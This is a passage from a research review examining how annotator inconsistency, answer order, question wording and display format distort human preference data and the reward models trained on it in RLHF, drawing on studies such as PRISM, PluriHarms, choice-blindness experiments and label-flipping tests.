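The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% share of non-attitudes cannot show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. The labels also depend heavily on judgment. The researchers labeled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and they consider this pattern evidence for their categories. But they chose that label partly because they thought nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. The scores do little to separate the types, since the average difference was between 31 and 37 points in each of the three larger groups.

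In some of the 44 cases, the participant may have rated both identical answers in the same turn rather than at different times. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that PRISM participants first rated answers from up to four models, then continued with their favorite and rated two new answers from it at each turn. If the model produced the same text twice, both copies would have appeared together. One of the 44 cases is a long reply to "Do you want to change the topic?" during a conversation about slavery, and the model is unlikely to have given that exact reply in two separate turns. Giving identical answers different scores in the same turn is odd, but it isn't evidence that a preference changed over time.

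The researchers also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool, in which 54.9% of 43,933 pairs had scores at least 15 points apart. The share stayed between 54% and 55% whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical, probably because the pool includes different answers to the same prompt, which people were supposed to score differently.

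### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

For the wording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Only seven pairs of prompts were similar enough to use. One researcher judged three pairs equivalent and decided which prompt was more harmful in the other four.

Scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%), but many of those annotators were right by the researchers' own standard. In about 106 cases, the annotator considered one prompt more harmful and rated it more than 15 points higher. The three equivalent pairs are a better test of stability.

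| Topic of the pair | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The last two pairs have similar rates of large differences but would affect training data differently. On the app prompts, annotators' judgments shifted in both directions and the average barely changed, so with more annotators the differences would mostly cancel out. On the reactor prompts, the average fell by 15 points, which is nearly three standard errors from zero even under the worst assumptions about how widely the differences varied. Adding annotators there would measure the shift more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

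The shift is a framing effect only if the two reactor prompts are requests for the same thing. The first mentions ignoring alarms, while the second gives the goal as getting more power from the reactor, which may sound less like sabotage. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt at different levels of harm, and kept up to two from each set. If both reactor prompts came from one set, they had told the model to make one more harmful than the other.

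The test also has no baseline for how many scores would have moved by 30 points with no change in wording, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. People who know little about reactors or software might be inconsistent on those topics anyway.

A supplementary survey of 15 people adds little evidence. It tested two reworded pairs and found a significant shift in one. The average shift was 17.7 points, but only two participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more on either pair. These figures are hard to reconcile, because nearly everyone else would have had to move by just under 15 points in the same direction.

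### Do consistent annotators see more harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. They conclude that inconsistency is more than random noise, because the less consistent annotators were also more permissive.

However, this part of the paper measures consistency without repeated items. It groups prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculates

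$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance for random sets of prompts she rated}}.$$

Someone who separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme will get a higher inconsistency score than someone who rates them all 100. A ceiling effect could therefore produce the link between inconsistency and harm ratings. Suppose two people with perfectly stable judgments rank five harmful prompts in the same order. One rates them 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The other is 30 points stricter, but the scale stops at 100, so her ratings are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. If both rate five harmless prompts at 10, their inconsistency scores are about 0.23 and 0.04. The stricter person looks far more consistent, although both are equally stable.

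This example doesn't prove that a ceiling caused the result, since careless annotators may also be more lenient. Repeating the same prompts, especially those rated near the middle of the scale, would help separate the two explanations.

The same measure is the basis for the paper's best-known figure, that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated panels of five people and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn from the more consistent half gave a different label for 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so for 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, which is probably where the 18.6% comes from. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed 17 labels, or 11.3%.

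Some of those labels would have changed anyway. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, and a panel of five can easily settle on either label for these. A comparison with a random half of the annotators would show how many changes were due to chance, but the paper doesn't include one. Li and colleagues also report that filtering moves average ratings by 13.2 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by about half as much. The researchers leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

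### Secretly swapped choices

Another way to study stability is to check whether people notice when someone else has changed their answer. In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photos of two faces, then secretly handed them the photo they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen it. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

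In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with model answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short answers from an Anthropic dataset. After half of the choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed only one answer, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." For each person, four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected.

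Participants failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that used Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. She then saw the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

The explanations suggest that people were less oblivious than the 91% implies:

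| What the explanation referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The answer the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

A swap counted as detected only if the person wrote that the answer shown wasn't the one they had picked. Nine people who never wrote this still described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed the swap but assumed it was a technical fault, or worked it out only when asked.

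The experiment shows that people often don't notice, or don't report, that their choice was recorded incorrectly. It also shows that a written explanation is poor evidence of why someone chose an answer, since people can write a plausible one for the answer they rejected. Developers shouldn't assume that asking annotators to justify their choices will catch mistakes.

This result does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants chose before the swap, when they could see both answers, and did not choose again. Someone could have a good reason for preferring one answer, forget which answer they chose, and then find something to like in the other. Both answers may have been acceptable, and participants could not compare them after the swap because only one was on screen. More than a third of the explanations matched the original choice, which suggests that many choices had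 some basis in the text.

The 91% figure also doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong, since annotation software doesn't normally swap people's answers. Wu's other experiments, which flip labels on purpose or test AI judges, don't measure how often human choices change either. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is better evidence of weak preferences. But those labels came from other people, so the figure combines instability with real disagreement. To separate the two, the same participants would have to compare the same pairs again, which Wu leaves for future work.

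## When should a reward model learn a framing effect, and when should it average out?

An order effect mostly averages out if each answer has an even chance of appearing first. A reward model learns the effect if order is linked to something in the text, such as the style of one of the models being compared. Wording and format are harder to handle because they can change how much weight raters give each feature of an answer, so averaging over two wordings may produce a compromise that matches nobody's view.

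### Adding a position term

Let $d$ be the gap between the scores of answers A and B when position has no influence, and let $b$ be the advantage of appearing first. The probability that an annotator chooses A is then

$$P(A) = \begin{cases} \sigma(d+b) & \text{if A appears first} \\ \sigma(d-b) & \text{if A appears second,} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, as before.

Statisticians know this term from sport, where teams win more often at home. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) credits Davidson and Beaver with adding it to the Bradley-Terry model in 1977, and applies it to the advantage of playing white in chess. Davidson and Beaver multiplied the strength of the player who goes first by a constant, which becomes an added term on a log scale (*Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package*, 2021).

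Some evidence suggests that attention works in a similar way. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. For a given difference between the bars, each extra second spent looking at one of them was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it. People may also look longer at a bar because they are already leaning toward it, so the association doesn't prove that looking changes the choice.

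If $d$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.3, annotators choose A 69% of the time when it appears first and 55% when it appears second. A reward model without a position term fits the log odds of A's overall share, which depends on how often A appeared first.

| Position effect $b$ | How often A appears first | Share choosing A | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 62.0% | 0.49 |
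| 0.3 | 70% | 64.8% | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 59.8% | 0.40 |

With balanced order, the estimate for a single pair works out as

$$\hat d = \ln\frac{e^{d}+c}{e^{-d}+c}, \qquad c = \frac{e^{b}+e^{-b}}{2}.$$

The estimate always has the same sign as $d$, so balanced order cannot make the worse answer look better. But $c$ grows with the position effect and pulls the ratio toward 1, which shrinks the estimate. This happens because annotators' choices depend less on the answers when position has a stronger effect.

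If the order is unbalanced, the sign can change. When $b = 1$, A, the better answer, would lose overall if it appeared first in fewer than 28% of trials.

Shrinking all rewards by the same proportion does little harm. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) gives the known solution to the last stage of RLHF, in which the ideal model multiplies the old model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the old model. If every reward shrinks by a fifth, a developer can get the same model by lowering $\tau$ by a fifth. But no setting of $\tau$ removes a false gap between the rewards of two answers while leaving the real gaps unchanged.

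### When order is tied to the source of an answer

Most pairs in a real dataset get only a few votes, often with the answers shown in only one order. If that order is random for each pair, nothing in the text predicts which answer came first, so the order effect still averages out over thousands of pairs.

But suppose the annotation software usually lists the newer of two models first. Although the reward model receives only the text, the newer model may use more headings or open its answers in a recognizable way. Those features then predict which answer wins, partly because they predict which answer came first. The reward model can therefore score them higher than annotators' preference for the features alone would justify.

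If the two models are equally good and $b$ is 0.3, putting the newer one first in 70% of pairs gives it a false lead of 0.12. Putting it first in every pair raises that lead to 0.30, so it would still come out ahead by 0.10 if its answers were worse by 0.20.

With more models, the error can exceed the position effect. Suppose three equally good models, A, B and C, are compared in pairs, with A always shown before B and C, and B always before C. If every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores end up about 0.20 apart at each step, so A leads C by about 0.40, although position adds only 0.30 to any one comparison.

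A source effect of this kind may not show up in how well the reward model fits. Xing shows that if presentation adds a fixed bonus to each answer, Bradley-Terry scores can include that bonus and still fit the choices perfectly. A language model whose answers always appear first against one rival has this kind of bonus. NVIDIA's researchers could not rule out a link between source and position in the HelpSteer data, so the preferences for one side there are hard to interpret.

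An ordinary reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can learn about position only through the text, whereas a judge that reads two answers together can directly favor one position. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one such judge, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 on an instruction-following test with the answers in one order and 29.6 with them in another.

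### Wording and format as changes in weights

The position term adds the same amount whatever the answers contain, but wording can change how much weight people give to an attribute. In the contraception survey, women gave more weight to effectiveness when the survey described failures instead of successes. Format can also change weights. People gave a fertility clinic's success rate more weight when they saw another clinic beside it.

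Suppose answer A has a benefit of 2 and a risk of 1, while answer B has a benefit of 1 and no risk. Each unit of benefit adds 1 to an answer's value, and the weight on risk depends on how the developer words the question.

| Wording | Weight on risk | Value of A | Value of B | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws attention to benefits | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 62% |
| Draws attention to risks | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 38% |
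| Equal mix of the two | | | | 50% |

A reward model trained on the equal mix gives A and B the same score, as if the weight on risk were −1, though neither group of annotators was indifferent between the answers. If annotators hold no firm view of risk and construct one from the question, the −1 comes from using each wording half the time, not from a weight they already held. Using the first wording for 70% of judgments would put A ahead by 0.20.

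Pooled choices don't show which mix of annotators produced them, since different mixes can produce the same share of choices for an answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify a mixture of annotator types, and that rankings of at least three answers are needed. Unrecorded wordings cause the same problem, because each wording in effect creates a different type of annotator.

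Dumoulin and colleagues simulated tuning a model on such a mixture. One simulated annotator liked iced coffee and the other liked hot coffee, and the dataset did not record who had made each choice. The tuned model served lukewarm coffee, which neither of them wanted. The researchers then tried this with a small language model and two simulated annotators, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones. The tuned model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model of either annotator's taste did. *AllotNet* (2026), which models decisions about humanitarian aid, raises the same worry that averaging judgments from many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds.

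Human preference data can produce a similar compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which recorded the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to produce harmful content. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both. Helpfulness and harmlessness are two different questions, but training would combine two wordings of the same question in the same way.

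Averaging over two wordings is reasonable when there is little reason to trust one more than the other. For example, a developer could use "which answer is more harmful?" and "which answer is less harmful?" equally.

Averaging across framings makes less sense when one version misleads people. Macchi and Zulato found that far fewer people chose surgery after reading cumulative deaths, which many misread, than after reading the additional deaths in each period. With an equal mix of the two, about 43% would choose surgery, so surgery would lose because half the respondents had read a confusing table. A developer should use only the clearer version.

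Users will see the wording of an answer, just as annotators do, so the reward model should learn to prefer wording that helps users understand.

### What Bradley-Terry training recovers

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects judgments but is missing from the reward model's input. An unrecorded wording fits this definition. Their theory assumes that the order of the options doesn't matter, so it covers order effects only once the order is balanced.

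If every pair of answers is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model provably ranks answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average win rate against the others. This matches the ranking by average value if hidden context, such as wording, adds random variation that is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer. A change in wording that shifts all answers by about the same amount, in no consistent direction, should therefore average out. Wording that makes people more wary of risk is not guaranteed to average out, because it lowers the scores of risky answers but not the others.

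Borda count also gives little weight to how much an answer matters to people. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The few who need the grants would benefit greatly, but they are outvoted, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Similarly, if 80% of annotators see a wording that makes them slightly prefer A, and 20% see one that makes them strongly prefer B, the reward model may score A higher even if B has the higher average value.

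Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators pay much more attention when they compare B with C than when they compare either with A. In one version, A beats B and C 60% of the time each, while B beats C 88% of the time. B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. Differences in attention can be large. In the experiment with the bars, the same difference affected the most sensitive participant's choices six times as much as the least sensitive participant's.

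A position effect that varies between pairs can cause the same error even when the order is balanced. Suppose A is a long answer with a score of 1.05, and B and C are short answers with scores of 1 and 0. Annotators skim when either answer is long, so the position effect $b$ is 1 in both of A's comparisons and 0 when B meets C. A then beats B 51% of the time and C 70% of the time, and B beats C 73% of the time. B's average win rate is 61.1% and A's is 60.5%, so B ranks first even though A has the higher score.

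This reversal happens only when the position effect is strong and the two answers are nearly equal in quality, so it would matter mainly in close cases. Still, it shows that using a single $b$ for every pair is a simplification. Glickman's model lets the advantage of playing white grow with the players' strength, although he found only slight evidence of this in 11,802 decisive games.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers in which the recorded preferences lean one way but the average gap in the fitted rewards has the opposite sign. The example doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

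The size of a reward gap also depends on how the developer chooses the pairs, even when framing sways nobody. Many developers generate $N$ answers to a prompt, mark the best as chosen and pair it with a weaker one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that if the labeler always identifies the best answer and the rejected answer is a separate random draw, the reward model ranks answers correctly, but the gaps between them grow with $N$. By the paper's formula, an answer better than 90% of the alternatives scores about 0.6 higher than a median answer when $N$ is 2, and about 4.1 higher when $N$ is 8.

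### Why more data do not remove the bias

More judgments reduce random error but not the bias from a fixed order. If A always appears first in the earlier example, 1,000 judgments would give an estimated gap of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.93. With 100,000 judgments, the interval would run from 0.79 to 0.81. The larger dataset makes the estimate look more certain, but both intervals exclude the correct gap of 0.50.

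A larger network or a different statistical method can't separate quality from position using the same choices because, as with the HelpSteer2 figures, many combinations of the two would explain the same log odds. Xing proves more generally that for any set of choice probabilities and any proposed rewards, some combination of presentation effects would produce exactly those probabilities. To separate the explanations, the developer needs to make a further assumption or collect the data differently, such as by showing A second in some trials. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related limit for hidden context, which is that no method can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited comparisons.

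In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe how, as the data grow, training moves toward the set of Bradley-Terry scores that best predicts the recorded choices. The criterion is Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If no set of scores can match the choices exactly, some error remains.

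Two simulated datasets of choices had the same best-fitting scores, even though one followed the Bradley-Terry formula and the other violated it.

| Comparisons | Average error, formula holds | Average error, formula fails |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The errors, measured in percentage points of predicted probability, fell in both datasets as the amount of data increased. Even with the most data, though, the error was more than twice as large in the dataset where the formula failed.

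Framing can distort a reward model's scores even when they fit the recorded choices. When A always appears first, for example, a score gap of 0.80 predicts those choices perfectly, so a developer who checks only the fit would find nothing wrong.

Xing's analysis of 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from anonymous models, found the results inconsistent with any single score per model (p = 0.008). The evidence lies in the overall pattern, since no set of three models stood out by itself. But the misfit was small, and the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. The evidence also weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06), and pooling different users and prompts could explain the pattern even if every voter paid attention. Bradley-Terry scores describe these votes well, though the scores may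 still include a bonus for position or style.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal it

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. If they collected those comparisons in the same way as the training data, the same presentation effects influence the test labels.

In the earlier example, the newer model's answers are worse by 0.20 but always appear first, and annotators choose them 52.5% of the time. A reward model that has learned the position effect favors the newer model and agrees with 52.5% of the held-out labels. One that correctly favors the older model agrees with only 47.5%, so the developer would discard the better reward model. If the test set balanced the order of answers, the correct reward model would agree with 54.9% of the labels and the biased one with 45.1%.

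Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, demonstrate the problem with two qualities that tend to occur together. They took answers already scored for truthfulness and instruction following, and generated preferences from a formula that gave instruction following three times as much weight as truthfulness. They trained reward models on sets of answers in which the correlation between the two qualities ranged from 0 to 0.9. They then tested the models on one set with the same correlation as the training data and another with a negative correlation.

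| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy hardly changed on familiar data but fell by nearly seven points on the shifted data. The experiment did not vary presentation, but an answer's source and its position on the screen could be correlated in the same way. This kind of failure is more likely to matter in RLHF, which pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers that may not follow the correlations in the training data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found a similar problem outside language: simulated agents performed very badly at their tasks even when the learned rewards accurately predicted held-out preferences.

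Recording the wording of each question helps only if the wording varies independently of the content. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, adding labels that judged the answers on the other criterion. They told each reward model which criterion applied. When the training data had helpfulness labels only for ordinary prompts and harmlessness labels only for prompts meant to provoke bad behavior, the models did well on new examples of those combinations, but their accuracy on the opposite combinations was just under 55%, close to guessing. That accuracy improved as the researchers mixed more of the opposite combinations into the training data.

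## What have experiments found about reward models inheriting these effects?

A limited search found no experiment showing that a reward model for text had inherited a framing effect from human annotators. In the closest studies, researchers trained tweet classifiers on labels collected with different versions of the annotation screen, learned rewards for a driving game from differently worded questions, or flipped labels at random. Their results make inheritance plausible, but a reward model can also pick up human-like habits from the language model it starts from, so finding such a habit in a reward model does not show where it came from.

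### The ideal test

A researcher would randomly split annotators into two groups and show both the same answer pairs, presented differently. For example, one group might be asked "which answer is better?" and the other "which answer is worse?". She would train one reward model on each group's choices, starting from the same language model with the same settings. Both reward models would then score the same new answers.

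Only gaps between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry model, so she would compare gaps. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores learned under the two presentations, the inherited effect for answers A and B is

$$\big[r_1(A)-r_1(B)\big]-\big[r_2(A)-r_2(B)\big].$$

In the earlier experiment on choosing and rejecting drugs, the gap was 1.09 when people chose and 0.34 when they rejected. If reward models fully inherited this framing effect, the difference between their gaps would also be 0.75.

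Two reward models would differ a little even if presentation had no influence, because their annotators are different people and training involves chance. The researcher therefore needs a third group that sees the same presentation as the first. The difference between the first and third groups' reward models is the baseline.

A test of order should also have one group always see a particular language model's answers first and the other group always see them second, since a random order would leave the reward model little to inherit.

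| Effect | Nearest experiment | Random assignment of people? | Source of training labels | What the researchers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of answers | None found | | | |
| Gain or loss wording | None found | | | |
| Other question wording | *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* | Yes | People | Rewards for a driving game |
| Comparison format | Bansal and colleagues | No | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Reward models for text |
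| Comparison format | Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | No | People | Reward models for text |
| Layout of labeling screens | *Annotation Sensitivity* | Yes | People | Tweet classifiers |

### Changing the question or the format

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* traces the effect of question wording through to the learned reward, though only in a simple game. Players learned that a delivery vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its destination. Three groups of nine then compared the same pairs of short routes. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the other two answered the questions about immediate outcomes and decision-making described earlier.

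The question about immediate outcomes made people's choices follow the points collected along each route slightly more closely (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making had no significant effect on choices. The researchers then learned rewards from each group's choices and used them to steer the vehicle. Both reworded questions led to near-perfect driving more often than the neutral one when the learning algorithm assumed that people had chosen the way the question encouraged. This last result is suggestive at best, because the researchers judged it by looking at performance curves and each group had only nine people.

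In a follow-up, the game included tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked ten people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to focus them on how well each route turned out. The only significant shift was instead toward judging whether the driver had made good decisions. So rewording a question can change people's choices in a direction its designers didn't intend.

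The evidence on format involves real reward models for text, but it has other limitations. The earlier comparison by Bansal and colleagues found that training on choices had a large advantage only when judges also made choices. Its training labels came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which labeled 47% of pairs equal when comparing answers, while people labeled 31% equal. The reward models trained on ratings and on choices also used different loss functions. However, when the researchers converted the ratings to choices before training, the advantage still depended on how judges evaluated answers, so the loss function is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

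Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had human labels in both formats, and their overall benchmark scores hide some larger differences:

| Reward model | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Standard Bradley-Terry on choices | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry on choices | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The reward model trained on ratings did better on hard chat questions and safety, while the standard one trained on choices did better on reasoning. How the developer used the labels apparently mattered at least as much as how annotators gave them, since the scaled version learned from the same choices as the standard one but scored much closer to the ratings model. The results therefore don't establish that choosing draws annotators' attention to correct reasoning.

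### Five ways to label a tweet

*Annotation Sensitivity*, a 2023 paper by Christoph Kern and colleagues, comes closest to the ideal design, although it trained classifiers instead of reward models and predates most work on the latter. The researchers randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they labeled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. In each version, three people labeled each of the same 3,000 tweets.

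| Version | Share labeled offensive | Share labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Each tweet: offensive, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators used each label least often when both labels appeared on one screen. Those who went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, used a label more often if it came in the first round. The researchers suspect that fatigue lowered the quality of the second round.

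They then trained a separate BERT classifier, an older, smaller kind of language model, on each version's labels, repeating the training ten times with different random seeds. The best evidence of inheritance is in the predictions about offensive language. The one-screen labels differed most from the rest, and so did the predictions of the classifier trained on them. Its chance-corrected agreement with the other four classifiers was between 0.68 and 0.75, while those four agreed with one another at 0.86 or above.

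The pattern did not carry over for hate speech. People who labeled hate speech in the second round disagreed most with the other groups, but the classifier trained on their labels did not stand out in the same way. Classifiers also did not do best on test labels from their own version, which would be expected if each had learned that version's peculiarities. Each version had only one group of annotators, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between people.

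A classifier can also inherit effects that a reward model would not. If a screen makes people more likely to call every tweet offensive, the classifier learns to predict a higher rate. A uniform increase like this cancels out when a reward model learns from pairs, because both answers benefit equally. Presentation matters for reward models if it helps some answers more than others, and the overall shares in the table cannot show whether it does. A limited search found no later study that repeated this design with reward models.

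### Flipping labels at random

Wu deliberately swapped the winner and loser in a random share of Anthropic's 160,800 training comparisons, then trained reward models from DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). He left the test labels unchanged.

The average score gap between winning and losing test answers halved when about 16.3% of training labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy hardly moved at low rates. These are the figures for DeBERTa:

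| Training labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs with a different winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

At 10%, about one test pair in nine had a different winner than under the reward model trained on the original labels. About 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed, and a developer watching only accuracy would probably miss the difference.

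The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why the gaps shrink so much faster than accuracy falls. If annotators choose A with probability $p$, and a share $s$ of labels flip at random, the recorded probability becomes

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If fewer than half the labels flip, $p'$ stays on the same side of one-half as $p$. The rhymed goldfish poem's lead of 0.80 would shrink to 0.52 at a flip rate of 16.3% and to 0.27 at 32.6%.

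The same formula implies that a perfectly fitted gap should halve by the time 25% of labels are wrong, and sooner if the gap started large. DeBERTa's figure fits this, but Gemma's is too high. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption. The estimate may instead be rough, since it comes from a curve through five flip rates, none of them between 30% and 50%. Both figures also leave out mistakes already in the dataset, which Wu puts at 10% to 15% of labels.

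Flipping close calls did much more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, DeBERTa picked a different winner in 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed only 23%. He argues that much of what a reward model learns comes from close calls. The loss function doesn't make this obvious, since it makes a bigger correction when a label contradicts a confident prediction. The result is worrying because framing effects also tend to be strongest in close calls.

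Wu next tested whether reward models trained on flipped labels would choose worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu took each reward model's highest-scoring answer from sets of increasing size. Wu then graded these answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. When that same model also chose the answers, the best of 64 graded 0.335 higher than a random pick. This improvement shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%. Every reward model's own scores still rose with the number of answers, so each appeared to be working.

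The grader in that test learned from the original labels, so it measures departure from those labels rather than from what people would want on reflection. If the original annotators favored some answers because of their position, the grader's quality scores would include that bias.

Random label flips only partly simulate framing effects. At rates below 50%, random flips can only weaken a preference, whereas a framing effect can also strengthen or reverse it. The test labels here also lacked the added errors, while ordinary test labels share any framing effect in the training data.

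Wu also found that reward models relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% were flipped. Even at 50%, when the labels carried no information, DeBERTa still tended to rank longer answers higher, so a reward model can have a systematic preference that did not come from its labels.

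### "Best" and "worst" prompts

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten openly available reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model works with, and each vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. The researchers then repeated the exercise with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

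The analysis of the scores used lists of words that experts had marked as positive or negative. With "best", nine of the ten reward models separated mildly positive words from very positive ones more sharply than they separated negative words from each other. With "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but only five of the ten models showed the reversal individually.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people focus on merits when choosing and on flaws when rejecting. They suggest that asking annotators which answer is better, rather than which is worse, may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among harmful answers.

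A simpler explanation is that a reward model with no framing bias could produce this pattern by making finer distinctions among plausible answers. "Mud" and "murder" are both hopeless answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so there is little reason to score them differently. When the question is about the worst thing, only "murder" is a serious candidate.

The experiment also varied the user's question rather than the annotator's question, which is not part of a reward model's input. Changing the prompt from "best" to "worst" reversed the average pattern, which suggests that positive annotation questions had not made reward models permanently insensitive to negative words. Those questions may still have had a weaker effect, since the expected pattern appeared in nine reward models for "best" but only five for "worst".

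The same study found that reward models often gave common words higher scores than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers also adjusted for sentiment.

| Prompt | Models favoring common words | After adjusting for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Greatest" | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| "Best" | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| "Worst" | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Sentiment accounts for most of the link for "best" but none of it for "worst". The researchers suspect that the preference for common words comes from pretraining, when a language model learns to expect such words by predicting ordinary text. Annotation seems a less likely source, because the wording of an annotator's question gives her no obvious reason to prefer common words.

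### Annotators' questions or pretraining?

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the starting model affects what a reward model favors. Reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to favor words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". To find out why, the researchers trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings.

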